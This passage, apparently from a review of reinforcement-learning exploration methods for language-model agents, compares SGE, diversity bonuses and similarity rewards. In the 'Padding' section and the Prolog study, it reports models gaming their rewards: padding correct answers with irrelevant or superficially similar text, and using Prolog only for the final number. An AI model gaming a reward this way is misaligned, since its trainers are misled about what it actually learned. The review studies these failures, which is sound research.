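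### Proposing strategies without paying for them

Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE), from Szot and colleagues, has a language model put its intentions into words, as ELLM does. But SGE rewards the agent only for completing the task, not for proposing or following a strategy, so it needs no similarity score to check whether the agent did what it proposed.

SGE changes how the model produces its attempts in three ways:

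1. The model writes a short strategy before each action, such as opening the menu of file types instead of typing a new ending into the file name.
2. The program samples the strategy at a higher temperature than the rest of the text.
3. In some attempts, the model sees strategies from an earlier attempt at the same task. It criticises those that failed and proposes something different, or takes inspiration from those that worked.

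Temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 2 changes these to about 70%, 22% and 7%. A higher temperature can vary an agent's actions without changing their effect. For example, an agent operating a phone may tap the same button at slightly different points. It is more likely to tap different buttons if it tries different strategies.

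In *Words as Beacons*, rewarding only success was not enough on the harder puzzles, probably because an untrained network has to learn what the subgoals mean. A language model can already act on written instructions, so a new strategy changes its behaviour immediately.

Szot and colleagues tested SGE on programming, operating a phone, using other apps through commands, and moving objects in a simulated house. The table gives success rates on tasks the models had not trained on.

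| Tasks | Before training | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Apps | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The GRPO agents also wrote a strategy before acting, so SGE's advantage came from the mixed temperatures and the reflection on earlier attempts. Reflection adds variety, and it can also pass on information such as which tests a program failed.

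On the programming tasks used for training, the original model solved 69% of problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. SGE's agent solved 73% with a single attempt, compared with 64% for the best alternative. On the household tasks, its single-attempt success rate was also higher than the original model's rate over many attempts. On the phone and app tasks it was lower, but when allowed many attempts, SGE's agent still solved problems that the original model had not.

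The alternatives included two exploration bonuses. One rewarded entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token. The other applied RND to the model's internal representation of each action and gave a bonus only when the attempt failed, whereas ExTra gives one only when the answer is correct. Both made the choice of tokens more varied, but neither exceeded the original model's limit, and the RND version did worse than GRPO with no bonus. This fits the argument for ExTra's correctness gate but doesn't test it directly, because ExTra also measures novelty differently and rewards whole answers.

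SGE depends on the model's ability to generate useful strategies. It barely helped a model with 600 million parameters, which almost never succeeded with or without it. Writing a strategy before every action also makes the agent slower.

### Padding, shallow variety and misplaced similarity

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) gives the clearest example of a model exploiting a diversity bonus. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct final answers and for diversity. The model learned to give the correct answer first, which secured the main reward, and then add random or irrelevant text to make its responses differ.

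The researchers tried multiplying the diversity reward by the cosine similarity between the problem and the response, so that unrelated text would earn less. The model then added random text that superficially resembled the problem. It did not do this when a reward model scored the entire response, because the added text then affected the main reward too. The researchers give examples of this behaviour but don't say how often it occurred.

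A correctness gate like ExTra's would not prevent this exploit, since the padded responses contain correct answers. Padding could also raise a diversity score without adding a new way to solve the problem. ExTra's higher pass@16 is better evidence of useful variety than a diversity score, because padding a correct answer doesn't solve any more problems.

Hu and colleagues also tested how much the measure of novelty matters. When ExTra rewarded new sequences of four words instead of new embeddings, pass@1 fell only from 52.0% to 51.0%, but pass@16 fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. They suggest that a model can earn the word-sequence bonus by paraphrasing a solution it can already produce. The embedding bonus rewards paraphrasing less, but it added about 200 seconds to each training step.

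Rewarding similarity can also make a model's answers less accurate. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, trained a small model to solve mathematics problems by writing programs in Prolog, a language based on logical rules. An extra reward encouraged the model to imitate a reference program, so it was not an exploration bonus. The reward combined the similarity between the two programs' embeddings with the overlap between the names used in them. The table shows its effect under four prompts when the model had one attempt at each problem.

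| Prompt | Similarity, before and after adding the reward | Accuracy, before and after adding the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.2 → 17.6 | 77.9% → 80.3% |
| Structured | 5.6 → 29.1 | 85.3% → 73.6% |
| Declarative | 31.2 → 33.3 | 34.4% → 33.1% |
| With self-correction | 1.6 → 4.5 | 74.4% → 79.7% |

Similarity rose under every prompt, but accuracy rose under two and fell under two. A program can therefore look more like the right one without being more likely to work. The results don't show that a similarity reward usually lowers accuracy.

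The most accurate model, trained without the similarity reward, had a different fault. It reasoned mostly in ordinary language and used Prolog only to produce the final number, although Mellgren and colleagues wanted a program whose logic people could check. They call this reward hacking.

### Risks carried over from games

Other concerns about bonuses for language models, such as the noisy television, rest mainly on experiments with game-playing agents. A model that only writes text can't encounter a noisy television in the usual sense, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. But GLANCE's agents earn a bonus when they fail to predict the next image, so a changing advertisement or a random animation could attract them as static attracted the agents in the maze.

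A model that writes text can also create its own noise. Yang and colleagues argue that bonuses for unlikely tokens, including the one used by Sun and colleagues, let a model raise its novelty score with incoherent text, but they don't measure this effect. Sun and colleagues' quality scores suggest that the reward model limited it when only 20% of tokens qualified for the bonus. The padding on mathematics problems shows that something similar can happen when the main reward doesn't depend on most of the response.

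A reward for diversity would encourage random text even on its own, so the padding is not a clean example of the "misalignment by composition" that Klissarov and colleagues thought might occur in chat agents.

It is also unclear which kind of bonus suits a language model best. Yang and colleagues found no study that compares the main novelty and confidence bonuses on a shared benchmark. Sun, Hu, Li and their co-workers tested models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on different tasks, so the bonus weights that worked best may not suit larger models.
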